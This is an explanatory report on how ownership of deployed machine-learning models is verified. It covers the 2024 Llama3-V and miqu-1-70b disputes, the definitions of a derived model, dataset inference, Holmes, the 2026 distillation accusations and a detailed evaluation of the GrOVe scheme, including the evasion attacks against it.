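# Requirements for verifying who owns a deployed machine-learning model: non-invasiveness, effectiveness, robustness and efficiency

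## What ownership verification is and who takes part

Ownership verification means establishing whether a machine-learning model that one party runs or publishes descends from a model that another party built. A model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. Producing good weights takes large amounts of data and computing power, but someone who obtains the file can copy them, change the numbers a little and present the model as original work. An ideal verification scheme would leave the owner's model unaltered, distinguish descendants from independently built models, withstand dishonest parties and run efficiently. Most current research concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and refers repeatedly to two incidents from 2024.

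### Llama3-V and miqu-1-70b

At the end of May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that takes images as well as text. Within days, pzc163 accused the project of copying in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Llama3-V had the same structure as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an openly published model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, and its code looked like the MiniCPM code with the variables renamed. It also had the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), including special units that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. But the MiniCPM code was public, so the Llama3-V developers could have reused it without attribution and still trained their own weights.

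The MiniCPM team replied in the same thread with tests of the weights. Llama3-V's weights ran correctly in MiniCPM's code after the parameters were renamed. A more telling test used characters written on bamboo during China's Warring States period. The team had recently scanned and annotated these characters and trained its model to read them, but had not published the images or announced the feature. It gave 1,000 of the images to several models built on Llama 3, Meta's open model, and counted how often each pair of models produced exactly the same reading. The overlap was 87% for Llama3-V and MiniCPM and zero for every other pair. MiniCPM misread 236 images and Llama3-V misread 194, including 182 that both misread. Together with the 87% overlap, this implies that the two models gave the same wrong reading more than a hundred times. Shared mistakes are harder to explain than shared correct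 answers, which two good models may reach independently, especially when only one team had the data to teach the skill.

Two of the developers apologised and said they would withdraw the model, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that one of them also said the third developer had written the code and had not answered requests for proof of originality. Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* quotes the admission that "our architecture is very similar", which does not concede that the weights were copied. The evidence for copied weights comes from the MiniCPM team's tests.

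Miqu-1-70b reached the public through a leak. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, an anonymous user uploaded the weights to Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024, with a note that the model expected prompts in the format used by Mistral, a French AI company. People began comparing its answers with those of Mistral-Medium, whose weights Mistral had not published. *Mistral Medium leak confirmed* (Demirkol, 2024) reproduces a post by one of them, who gave little weight to matching answers on standard puzzles but found identically phrased answers in Russian conclusive.

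On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. Quantising a model means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A watermark is a hidden mark that an owner puts into a model to recognise it later. Mensch's statement ended speculation about the model's origin, but it did not include a reading of the watermark. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's page, users asked whether quantisation had bypassed the watermark.

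Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) later compared miqu's weights with those of Llama 2-70B in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained from separate starts have their internal units in unrelated orders. The test pairs each unit of one model with a similar unit of the other and checks whether paired units hold the same position in both models, as they should if one model descends from the other. They found that miqu derives from Llama 2-70B. This agrees with Mensch's account of the model's ancestry, but Llama 2 is Meta's, so the test does not by itself establish that Mistral retrained it.

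### Models, and how people take them

A trained model turns an input into an output by arithmetic on its weights. An image classifier receives a picture and returns a label, often with a probability for each possible label. An LLM receives text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers, which complicates any verification scheme that compares texts.

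Developers deploy models in two main ways. Some publish the weights, usually under a licence that restricts their use or requires attribution. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send inputs and receive outputs through an interface (an API).

How a model can be taken depends on how it is made available. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, distinguish someone who lawfully obtains a copy and then breaks the licence from someone who has only paid access and reconstructs the model from its answers. This reconstruction, called model extraction, does not require access to the weights. The attacker sends many inputs, records the outputs and trains a new model, called a surrogate, to reproduce them. Whether every case of training on another model's outputs is theft is disputed.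 Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, add leaks through insiders or cyberattacks, and cite miqu as an example.

Few people who take a model deploy it unchanged. They may fine-tune the weights (train them further on new data), quantise them or merge them with another model's. They may also leave the weights as they are but add a system prompt or a document search that changes the model's answers. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) represents the suspect model M_t as a transformation T of the source model M_s, written M_t = T(M_s). Verification tests whether such a transformation connects the two. An independent model is trained separately and has no such connection.

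### Accuser, responder and verifier

*GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024) describes three roles in an ownership dispute. The accuser owns the protected model, the responder owns the suspect model, and a verifier whom both trust decides between them. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same roles but calls them accuser, suspect and judge.

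The verifier is needed because a responder with a stolen model will try to disguise it, and an accuser may want to harm a rival who stole nothing. In the procedure Waheed and colleagues describe, the accuser names a responder, and the verifier first confirms that each side has supplied the model it actually deployed and that the accuser's model was registered earlier. The verifier then draws a new set of inputs, sends them to both models and passes the outputs to an algorithm that classifies the responder's model as a surrogate or as independent. It is simplest for both owners to give the verifier their models. Owners may refuse because they want to keep their models confidential, and Waheed and colleagues suggest cryptographic protocols and secure hardware as alternatives but don't work out the details.

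Neither of the 2024 cases had an independent verifier. The MiniCPM team made the accusation, devised and ran the tests, and announced the result. This was tolerable because the team also re-uploaded the Llama3-V weights after their original page had vanished, so others could repeat the tests. In the miqu case, the responder never came forward under a real name.

Much of the LLM literature also leaves out the verifier. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two parties, an adversary and a "model owner (or auditor)", and Yang and colleagues let the owner do the querying. This is enough for an owner deciding whether to complain, but it is a weaker basis for a ruling because, as Lederer and colleagues note, the burden of proof generally lies with whoever claims the right.

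Ownership verification has two stages, whoever runs the test. Shao and colleagues write them as two functions. Extract takes the protected model and returns evidence, a compact record of something distinctive about that model. Verify takes the suspect model and the evidence and returns 1 for a match or 0 for none. Liu and colleagues call the stages claim generation and claim verification, and they describe 16 schemes this way. In their account, the evidence is a trigger set, which consists of inputs x₁ to xₙ, each paired with a response yᵢ that the protected model gives and other models should not. In the second stage, the judge sends the inputs to the suspect model and upholds this part of the claim if the share of the n responses that match exceeds a threshold T fixed in advance. The judge also runs the set on the accuser's own model, because a trigger set that fails on that model cannot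 support the claim.

### What the tester can see

In the second stage, what the tester can examine depends on their access to the suspect model. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the weights and internal workings, as Zhu and colleagues did with miqu after the upload. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a paid service can. The owner always has white-box access to the protected model.

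Both kinds of test are possible when a model's weights are published. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) attributes the exposure of Llama3-V to black-box methods. That description fits the bamboo-character test, but the MiniCPM team also had the weights and ran them in its own code. If the developers had offered Llama3-V only through an interface, the team could not have seen the renamed parameters, but the bamboo test would still have worked.

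### Watermarks and fingerprints

The evidence is either a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is a mark that the owner deliberately puts into the model to find later. In one scheme that Liu and colleagues describe, the owner fine-tunes an image classifier to give randomly chosen wrong labels to a secret set of unrelated pictures. A suspect model that gives the same labels probably derives from the owner's. A fingerprint is a distinctive feature that the model already has, which a tester can read without changing the model. MiniCPM's particular mistakes on bamboo characters served as a fingerprint, although nobody had planned them for that purpose.

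In practice, watermarks and fingerprints differ mainly in timing. An owner has to insert a watermark before releasing the model, which alters the weights, but can take a fingerprint from a model that has been public for years.

Researchers use the terms "fingerprint" and "watermark" in different ways. According to Xu and colleagues, "model fingerprinting" once covered only methods that leave the model unchanged, until designers of injected triggers began calling their marks fingerprints too. Xu and colleagues accept the broader usage and divide fingerprinting into "intrinsic" and "invasive" varieties. Yang and colleagues, writing in late 2026, do the same and give model watermarking as another name for the invasive variety. Shao and colleagues keep the older division and class every injected mark as a watermark. Lederer and colleagues use a third meaning from film and audio protection, in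 which a fingerprint is a mark that differs from copy to copy and so identifies the recipient. Mistral could have traced the miqu leak this way if it had given each early-access customer a differently marked copy. From here on, this report follows the older division, in which a watermark is any mark that somebody inserted, whatever its designers call it, and a fingerprint is a feature the model had anyway.

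Ownership verification is also easily confused with watermarking a model's output. Text watermarking biases an LLM's choice of words so that a detector can later recognise a passage as machine-written, and similar techniques exist for images. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) separates the question of whether somebody trained another model independently of one's own from the question of whether a given text arose independently of it. For example, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay has used the model's text without stealing the model. Many text watermarks are also applied by the software that picks each word, so they are lost when a thief copies only the weights. Some designers train the signal into the weights, but Xu and colleagues still count these methods as text watermarking because their purpose is to trace the text.

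### Proof after the fact

Ownership verification does not prevent theft. Methods that aim to prevent it, such as encrypting the weights or making the model useless without a key, form a separate line of work that Lederer and colleagues call proactive. They describe ownership verification as "a weak form of protection", because the owner must already know of or suspect the misuse and must have some access to the suspect model. Shao and colleagues also treat finding suspect models as a separate task, which relies on hints such as similar performance or an identical number of parameters. In both 2024 cases, outsiders noticed the resemblance and made it public.

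The case for verification is that it could deter theft. Liu and colleagues, and later Waheed and colleagues, argue that because extraction is difficult to prevent, it helps to make thieves expect exposure, which leaves them less to gain. How much less depends on what follows exposure. The Llama3-V developers lost their model and some of their reputation within a week of the launch, but users had already downloaded it several thousand times. Mistral's ownership of miqu was publicly confirmed, yet the company apparently had no plans to have the model removed, as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported. In a comment, Mensch suggested that the uploader consider attribution.

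## What counts as a stolen model

Whether a verdict on a suspect model is correct depends on how "derived" is defined. Both incidents of 2024 involved copied weights, which any definition covers. Disputes are harder when the developer never had the owner's weights, or lawfully started from the same public model as the owner.

### Weights, outputs or training data

Shao and colleagues treat a suspect model as derived if it "inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters", or weights, from the source model, and with them its behaviour. This applies regardless of how the suspect model's owner obtained the weights or whether the owner later fine-tuned or quantised the model.

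Waheed and colleagues designed their scheme for graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked data such as papers that cite one another. They assume a thief who can only send queries, so they count surrogates trained on the protected model's outputs as stolen, along with models built from its weights. A surrogate can have a different architecture from the original and share no weights with it.

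The difference matters most to a company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights private. Shao and colleagues mention imitation through queries as one of the threats to such companies, but their definition of a stolen model excludes surrogates with newly trained weights, so a fingerprint could miss every surrogate and still be perfect under that definition.

Waheed and colleagues also distinguish model ownership from dataset ownership. Under dataset ownership, any model trained on the owner's data counts as stolen, even if its developer trained it from scratch and never touched the owner's model. Under model ownership, the same model is independent. Applied to six cases, the three standards give these answers:

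| Suspect model | Inherited weights (Shao and colleagues) | Weights or outputs (Waheed and colleagues) | Dataset ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuned copy | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Merge with another model | Counts if the inherited part is "substantial" | Counts | Counts |
| Student distilled from outputs | Does not count | Counts | Depends on whether traces of the data reach the student |
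| Trained from scratch on the same data | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Fine-tuned from the same public base | Does not count | Does not count | Counts only if the fine-tuning data are the same |

None of the three standards settles whether the copying was allowed. Many fine-tuned copies of open models derive from them with the developer's permission.

### Merged models and siblings

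The simplest way to merge two models of the same architecture is to average their weights, giving aA + (1 − a)B, where A is the owner's weights, B is the other model's weights, and a is the owner's share. Shao and colleagues include merged models among the derivatives in their benchmark. When a is one half, both parents' owners have a good claim, and the definition allows both to be right. The owner's claim is doubtful when a is one twentieth, and the definition sets no threshold for "substantial" that would settle it.

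Merging tends to work best when both parents come from one public base, because their internal units are then in the same order. Write the base's weights as W, the owner's as W + P and the other model's as W + Q, where P and Q are the changes from each developer's fine-tuning. The merge is then W + aP + (1 − a)Q, where a is the owner's share. The merge contains all of W however small a is, so a test that only measures how similar the weights are would report a match with the owner's model even when a is zero and the merge contains none of the owner's work.

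When a is zero, the suspect is a sibling, a second model fine-tuned from the same base. This is common because many companies download the same open model and train it further on their own data. Under Shao and colleagues' definition, the sibling does not count as stolen, because it inherited its weights from the base. But they also ask that a fingerprint be distinctive to a "model lineage", meaning a base and all its derivatives, so siblings share a lineage. Such a fingerprint can help the base's developer but can't settle a dispute between two companies that fine-tuned the base.

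In 2024, the MiniCPM team had to distinguish copying from shared ancestry, because its model and Llama3-V would both have been built on Llama 3 even if nobody had copied anything. The team's bamboo-character test ruled out shared ancestry as the explanation for the two models' matching readings, because the other models built on Llama 3 did not produce them.

### Dataset inference

Siblings differ mostly in the data that their developers used for fine-tuning. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed dataset inference in 2021 as a way to look for traces of such data in a classifier. A classifier in effect divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, separated by its decision boundary. A slight alteration is enough to change the label of an image close to the boundary. Training tends to push the training images away from the boundary, so they can usually be altered more than images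 outside the training set before their labels change.

*Holmes* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The owner takes an image x from the private training set and, for each label t, finds the smallest change δ that makes the protected model V return that label, so that V(x + δ) = t. The distance between x and x + δ is recorded for each label, so ten labels give ten distances per image. The owner repeats the measurement on public images that V did not train on, then trains a small classifier to tell private images from public ones by their distances alone.

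The owner next measures the distances of both groups of images on the suspect model. If the owner can only query the model, they add noise to each image until its label changes. The small classifier scores the results, and the owner compares the two groups' scores with a statistical test. This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the suspect model treated both groups alike. The owner concludes that the model is stolen if the private images score higher and the p-value is very small.

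Suppose that a hospital and a university each license the same archive of scans and each train a classifier from scratch. Both training runs push the scans away from the decision boundary, so dataset inference would flag the university's model as stolen. The distances from the boundary are evidence of which scans a model learned from, and they would look much the same whether or not the university had ever seen the hospital's model. If the hospital owned the archive and had licensed it to nobody, the result would support a legitimate complaint about the use of its data. But the university did not copy the hospital's model, so a test of model ownership must not flag it.

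Models trained on the same data can still be told apart. Waheed and colleagues compared 54 pairs of graph networks, each pair trained on identical data, and could distinguish the two models in every pair by plotting their embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each item). They concluded that embeddings could support claims about models but probably not about datasets.

Dataset inference can also flag models that are not stolen by its own standard. Zhu and colleagues split the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, into two halves with no image in common. They fine-tuned two networks of different designs, one on each half. Dataset inference flagged each as stolen from the other, with p-values of 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻²⁸. It also flagged a third network, fine-tuned on noisy copies of the first half, that classified only 64% of images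 correctly. Zhu and colleagues think these errors probably occurred because both halves contain the same sorts of pictures, from which the models learned similar "common features".

### Holmes

Holmes, a method by Zhu and colleagues, is meant to subtract these common features before models are compared. It applies to image classifiers fine-tuned from a public base and requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each label. The owner builds two additional models, called shadow models, and leaves the protected model V unchanged.

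The first shadow model, P, starts as a copy of V. The owner picks the 10% of training images that V has learned best, stamps a small pattern on them, gives them all the same wrong label and trains the copy further on these and the remaining images. P still classifies ordinary images well, but its responses to the chosen 10% no longer match V's. For one of these images, x, V(x) − P(x) should therefore cancel most of what any competent model would have learned and leave what V learned from those images.

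The second shadow model, B, represents a model that shares V's public base but was not stolen from V. The owner fine-tunes the public base on the training set without the half that V learned best, so B is never trained on the chosen images. The owner then trains a small classifier to distinguish V(x) − P(x) from B(x) − P(x). To test a suspect model S, the owner computes S(x) − P(x) for 100 of the chosen images. If the classifier assigns significantly more of these differences to V than to B, the owner concludes that S is stolen.

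Zhu and colleagues tried six ways of stealing a model, from copying it outright to training a new one on its labels. Holmes flagged all six on both CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, and did not flag the independent model for either dataset. Dataset inference flagged both independent models. When the researchers left out B, the honest model used for comparison, Holmes also flagged the independent CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that it depends heavily on that comparison to avoid false accusations.

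These experiments are easier than the dispute between siblings in one respect, because the independent models started from a different version of the public base (OpenAI's CLIP) than the protected model did and were fine-tuned on different images. A rival who took the owner's exact base and trained it on closely similar data would be a harder test. B resembles such a rival, but Holmes uses B to train its classifier, so success in recognising B is weak evidence of how it would classify a new sibling. The "common features" in the CIFAR-10 experiment also came largely from similar data, since the two networks had different designs and could not share weights.

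### The distillation dispute of 2026

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Shao's and Waheed's definitions differ on this case.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it described resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that month that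 DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs.

Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It reported that the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If accurate, this is good evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers in bulk, but weaker evidence about what any finished model learned from them. Anthropic described no test of the three companies' models.

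Waheed and colleagues' definition of a surrogate, a model trained on the original's input–output pairs to mimic it, also does not clearly cover every use that Anthropic described. Some requests asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which would give a student model text to imitate. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, so that a developer could reward another model for high marks. A model trained on those grades learns from Claude's judgments without reproducing Claude's answers.

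*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a further complaint in June about operators linked to Alibaba. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had developed its new Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model. *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft* (Ruwitch, 2026) noted that Anthropic itself had not made this accusation.

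In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint US advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The entries on the first five list the American models that each company allegedly used and the skills it sought, but do not compare the resulting models with the American ones. The DeepSeek entry includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although those two American models came out in the second half of 2025 and R1 had appeared early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but those sources cannot explain the original R1.

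Moonshot did not answer Ruwitch's enquiry, though Chinese media reported that it denied the claim about K3. Alibaba had not responded when the state newspaper Global Times published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. China responded to the September advisory by dismissing the American claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

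Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* reports that Elon Musk agreed under cross-examination that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. He was testifying in his US lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman.

The public accusations against the Chinese models rest largely on what American providers observed in their own traffic. An ownership test would provide different evidence by comparing the suspect model with Claude and with models known to be independent of it. Even a strong resemblance would need careful interpretation, because chatbot answers are widespread on the web and can enter a training set without anyone querying the chatbot. If every accusation were true, the student models still wouldn't count as derived under Shao and colleagues' definition, since nobody alleges that the companies took Claude's weights this way.

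### Whether distillation infringes a right

No court had ruled on the question when Ruwitch reported in July 2026. Copyright looks like a weak basis for a claim. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, cites the American case *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which confirmed that copyright requires a human author. If nobody holds copyright in a chatbot's answers, training on them does not infringe copyright. Karim adds that distillation copies behaviour, and that copyright does not cover methods of operation or functional processes.

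American AI companies are also in an awkward position, because they argue in other lawsuits that training on copyrighted work is fair use. On 1 September the US Justice Department supported that argument in a case against OpenAI. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, notes that the security agencies condemned Chinese distillation eight days later, and argues that Washington cannot consistently hold both positions. In their advisory, the agencies object to fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use, which is compatible with the fair use argument. They also object to learning from somebody else's output, which is harder to reconcile with it.

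Trade-secret law is a poor fit too. The Center for Data Innovation notes that a model's outputs are not trade secrets, and that a company would struggle to link the student model's abilities to the outputs taken. IIPLA's *Policy experts urge measured response to Chinese AI model distillation practices* also says such a claim is unlikely to succeed, because any legitimate user could obtain the same kind of outputs.

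Breach of contract is a more direct complaint, since providers' terms often forbid distillation. The Center for Data Innovation thinks that campaigns using thousands of fake accounts probably violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but doubts that American prosecutors could enforce that law against people in China. For a computer-fraud claim, the account records matter more than any test of the student model. A reliable ownership test would help most with the trade-secret claim, which lacks evidence connecting the two models. It could also help show how much distillation contributes to the threat, a question that Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants answered before governments impose new restrictions.

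## The four requirements, worked through on one scheme

Whichever definition of theft applies, somebody has to run a test, and a test can fail in several ways. Waheed and colleagues ask four things of an ideal one:

- It should minimise utility loss, so that the protected model does its job about as well as it would without the scheme.
- It should be effective, telling surrogates from independent models with few false positives and few false negatives.
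- It should be robust, which they define as staying effective against a dishonest responder.
- It should be efficient, adding little computation.

GrOVe is a scheme designed to meet these requirements, and it is simple enough to follow from start to finish. The original experiments, from 2023, test its effectiveness, robustness and efficiency in turn.

When Waheed and colleagues reject watermarks for changing how a model is trained, they also call the first item the "non-invasive requirement". But avoiding a loss of utility is a different demand from leaving the model unmodified. Their conference poster mixes the two again, defining non-invasive as "No utility drop for target model" but giving the result as "No modification of target". Leaving a model unmodified guarantees that it loses no utility, but a model can also be modified without becoming less accurate.

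*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. The owner adds random noise to the embeddings the model outputs, and the size of the noise later helps set the threshold for calling another model stolen. In tests, the noise lowered an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 94.7%. A graph network's accuracy on a protein dataset went from 71.0% to 72.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. The graph network lost no measurable utility, but the noise still changed the outputs its users received. In that case, the scheme meets the requirement as the list words it, but not as the paper's other name for it suggests.

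The robustness requirement covers only the responder. Waheed and colleagues rely on the registration step to deal with dishonest accusers.

### How GrOVe works

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In DBLP, one of the datasets in the experiments, the nodes are 17,716 publications and the edges are citations between them. Each publication has 1,639 numbers that describe its keywords. A graph neural network trained on this data predicts which of four categories a publication belongs to.

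In GraphSAGE, a common design, each layer of the network averages the numbers of a node's neighbours, joins the average to the node's own numbers, and uses learned weights to turn the result into a new list. The list produced after two or three layers is the node's embedding, which reflects both the publication's keywords and its place in the citation network. One more layer converts the embedding into a category, but some services return the embedding itself because customers can use it for other purposes, such as recommendations.

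Waheed and colleagues assume a service of this kind. The thief trains the surrogate to reproduce the service's embeddings, so a successful theft leaves the two sets of embeddings close together. An independent network trains from a different random start and isn't trained to match the service, so its embeddings need not be close, even if it learned from the same data.

The verifier feeds the same graph to both models and compares them node by node. For a node v, let h(v) be the protected model's embedding and g(v) the suspect's. The verifier takes the squared difference in each coordinate j:

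d_j(v) = (h_j(v) − g_j(v))²

If embeddings had three coordinates, (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3) would give the distance vector (1, 0, 4). The networks in the experiments had hidden layers of 256 units, so the real vectors are much longer.

Waheed and colleagues train a small neural network, the similarity classifier, that takes the whole vector of these differences as input and labels the pair of embeddings similar or not similar. They also tried a simpler method, which reduced the differences to a single distance and called the suspect stolen if that distance fell below a threshold, but the distances for surrogates and independent models overlapped, and the error rates were high.

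To train the similarity classifier, the verifier needs models whose origin is certain, so it has to build both surrogates extracted from the protected model and independent models trained without it. Each node in the verification graph gives one "similar" example per surrogate and one "not similar" example per independent model, so a handful of models gives hundreds or thousands of examples.

The verdict is a majority vote among the nodes. Let s(v) be 1 if the classifier finds the pair for node v similar and 0 if it does not. With n nodes, the verifier declares the suspect a surrogate when

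(1/n) Σ s(v) > 1/2.

In the experiments, about 90% of pairs matched when the suspect model was a surrogate and about 10% when it was independent. The exact threshold did not matter because the gap was so wide.

GrOVe is non-invasive because it only reads embeddings that the network already computes. But the verifier needs those embeddings, so if the protected model returns only labels to customers, the verifier must have access to the model's internal workings.

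### The 2023 results

The experiments used three network architectures and six datasets, ranging from a graph of 3,025 computer science papers (ACM) to one of 34,493 researchers linked by co-authorship (CoAuthor). Waheed and colleagues trained the protected and independent models on the same 40% of each dataset, extracted the surrogates with a separate 40%, and kept 10% for measuring accuracy and 10% for verification. This split makes both independent models and surrogates harder to classify correctly, because the independent models share the protected model's training data and the surrogates do not.

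The researchers stole models in two ways. In one, the thief knows which nodes of the query graph are connected. In the other, the thief knows only each node's features and has to estimate the connections. The similarity classifier trained only on surrogates stolen the first way. For each protected model, the researchers tested it on 27 new independent models and 18 new surrogates, and they ran each experiment five times.

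GrOVe caught every surrogate from both attacks. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of independent models on the Amazon dataset (products linked when customers buy them together), 2.2% on ACM and 0.2% on PubMed, a citation network. It flagged none on the other three datasets. The Amazon figure is about three of the 81 independent models in each run. The paper's figures contradict the poster's claim of "Zero false-positives".

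These are good results, but the test models resembled those used to train the similarity classifier. They had the same architectures and training datasets, and mostly differed only in their random initialisation. The experiment shows that the classifier recognises new models of familiar kinds, but is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

#### Evasion

A thief who knows about the test can try to defeat it by showing the verifier a model that wasn't stolen instead of the one in service, or by transforming the surrogate's embeddings before anyone sees them. For example, rotating all the embeddings together changes every coordinate but preserves the distances between nodes, so the embeddings remain as useful as before.

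Waheed and colleagues rely on the verifier's check of the deployed model to detect the first trick. The verifier counters the second by inspecting the model for non-standard layers that could be transforming the embeddings. Waheed and colleagues did not test whether GrOVe itself could detect transformed embeddings.

They tested several ways of altering the surrogate's weights. Fine-tuning the whole surrogate on more data did not help the thief avoid detection, although it made most of the surrogates slightly more accurate. On CoAuthor, the fine-tuned surrogates were more accurate than the protected model, at about 93.6% against 92.6%, and GrOVe still detected all of them.

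It also detected every model produced by double extraction, in which the thief extracts a second surrogate from the first to get further from the original model. On CiteSeer, another citation network, the extra step reduced a surrogate's accuracy from about 76% to 68%, but on CoAuthor it made almost no difference.

Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, defeated the basic version of GrOVe. On most datasets, GrOVe began to miss surrogates once the thief had pruned 20% to 30% of the weights, but the surrogates' accuracy did not fall by more than five percentage points until over 40% were pruned. A thief who pruned an amount between those levels could keep a usable model that the test often missed.

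Waheed and colleagues remedied this by adding pruned surrogates, with up to 40% of their weights removed, to the similarity classifier's training examples. GrOVe then missed almost no surrogates pruned within that range. False accusations fell to 1.4% on Amazon and to zero on ACM, but rose from 0.2% to 0.7% on PubMed. The researchers assume that an accuracy loss of more than five points would deter thieves from pruning further, though that depends on what the thief wants the model for. They also conjecture that the same kind of training could counter future methods of evasion, but the verifier would have to know a method before producing examples of it.

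In a last experiment, they trained surrogates to push their embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution unlike the original's. GrOVe identified all of these surrogates too, but the training had failed to change the distribution, so we learn little from this about how GrOVe would perform against a successful attack of this kind.

#### Running time

Preparing a test took between 48 minutes and just under three hours on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors, depending on the dataset and architecture. This included training six independent models, two surrogates with their pruned variants, and the similarity classifier. Waheed and colleagues consider this reasonable because the test is needed only when there is a dispute, and most models will never be in one.

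Their timings also show that the preparation took eight to twelve times as long as training the protected model. For a network that trains in 20 minutes, that is at most four hours, which is manageable. The same ratio would make the method impractical for a large language model, because a single training run can already be the owner's largest expense.

### How GrOVe has fared since

GrOVe performed less well in a later test than in its designers' own. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, ran GrOVe's released code on extracted surrogates as part of a large comparison of attacks and defences. It caught 74% of these stolen models and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of independent ones.

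The difference may come from which outputs the thief could see. Waheed and colleagues had warned that GrOVe could miss surrogates that imitate the original only loosely, though they knew of no such attack on graph networks. Loosely imitating the labels does not seem to be enough to escape detection, since GrOVe still caught some doubly extracted Amazon surrogates that agreed with the protected model on only about 70% of labels. But those surrogates had learned from embeddings. In Zhao and colleagues' threat model, the thief receives labels or probabilities, so training does not directly push the surrogate's embeddings towards the original's. Zhao and colleagues do not break down their detection rate by attack, so this explanation is a guess.

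Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026) tested GrOVe in *CITED* with the same family of extraction attacks as the original experiments. On CiteSeer, GrOVe scored 63.1 out of 100 and their own scheme scored 66.5. On a network of physics co-authors, the scores were 48.0 and 61.7. The score combines how well a scheme flags surrogates and how well it clears independent models over a range of thresholds, so a scheme with a middling score can still make few mistakes at its best threshold. They also argue that GrOVe's auxiliary models require too many resources for large services.

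In *COPYCOP*, Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026) tested the trick that Waheed and colleagues had left to inspection. They transformed the surrogates' embeddings and counted how often this changed GrOVe's answer about which of two models, one surrogate and one independent, was the surrogate. Adding a constant to every coordinate never changed the answer. Rotation changed up to 16% of answers, depending on the architecture. Rotating the embeddings and multiplying them by five changed no answers for two of the five architectures, but changed between 28% and 48% for the other three. Mixing the coordinates at random and scaling each by a different amount changed about half the answers for those same three.

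GrOVe has this weakness because it compares the models one coordinate at a time. It also cannot compare embeddings of different lengths, so a thief can block the test by giving the surrogate longer embeddings. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti count such cases as complete failures, which brings GrOVe's average failure rate to between 15% and 26%, depending on the architecture. Without these cases, the averages range from about 1% to 13%.

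Their alternative, which does not depend on coordinates, looks for inputs where a small change to a node's features leaves the protected model's embedding almost unchanged. If the embedding stays the same, any transformation of it does too, so a surrogate should be insensitive at the same points. Rotating, uniformly scaling or lengthening the embeddings had no effect on this test. Adding constants, which had not affected GrOVe, changed up to 26% of the test's answers.

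A verifier who can inspect the suspect model should easily find a layer that rotates the embeddings, but an owner with access only to a rival's public interface cannot look for one. GrOVe's robustness to this trick therefore depends on someone who has the authority to make the responder hand over the model.

### Other lists of requirements
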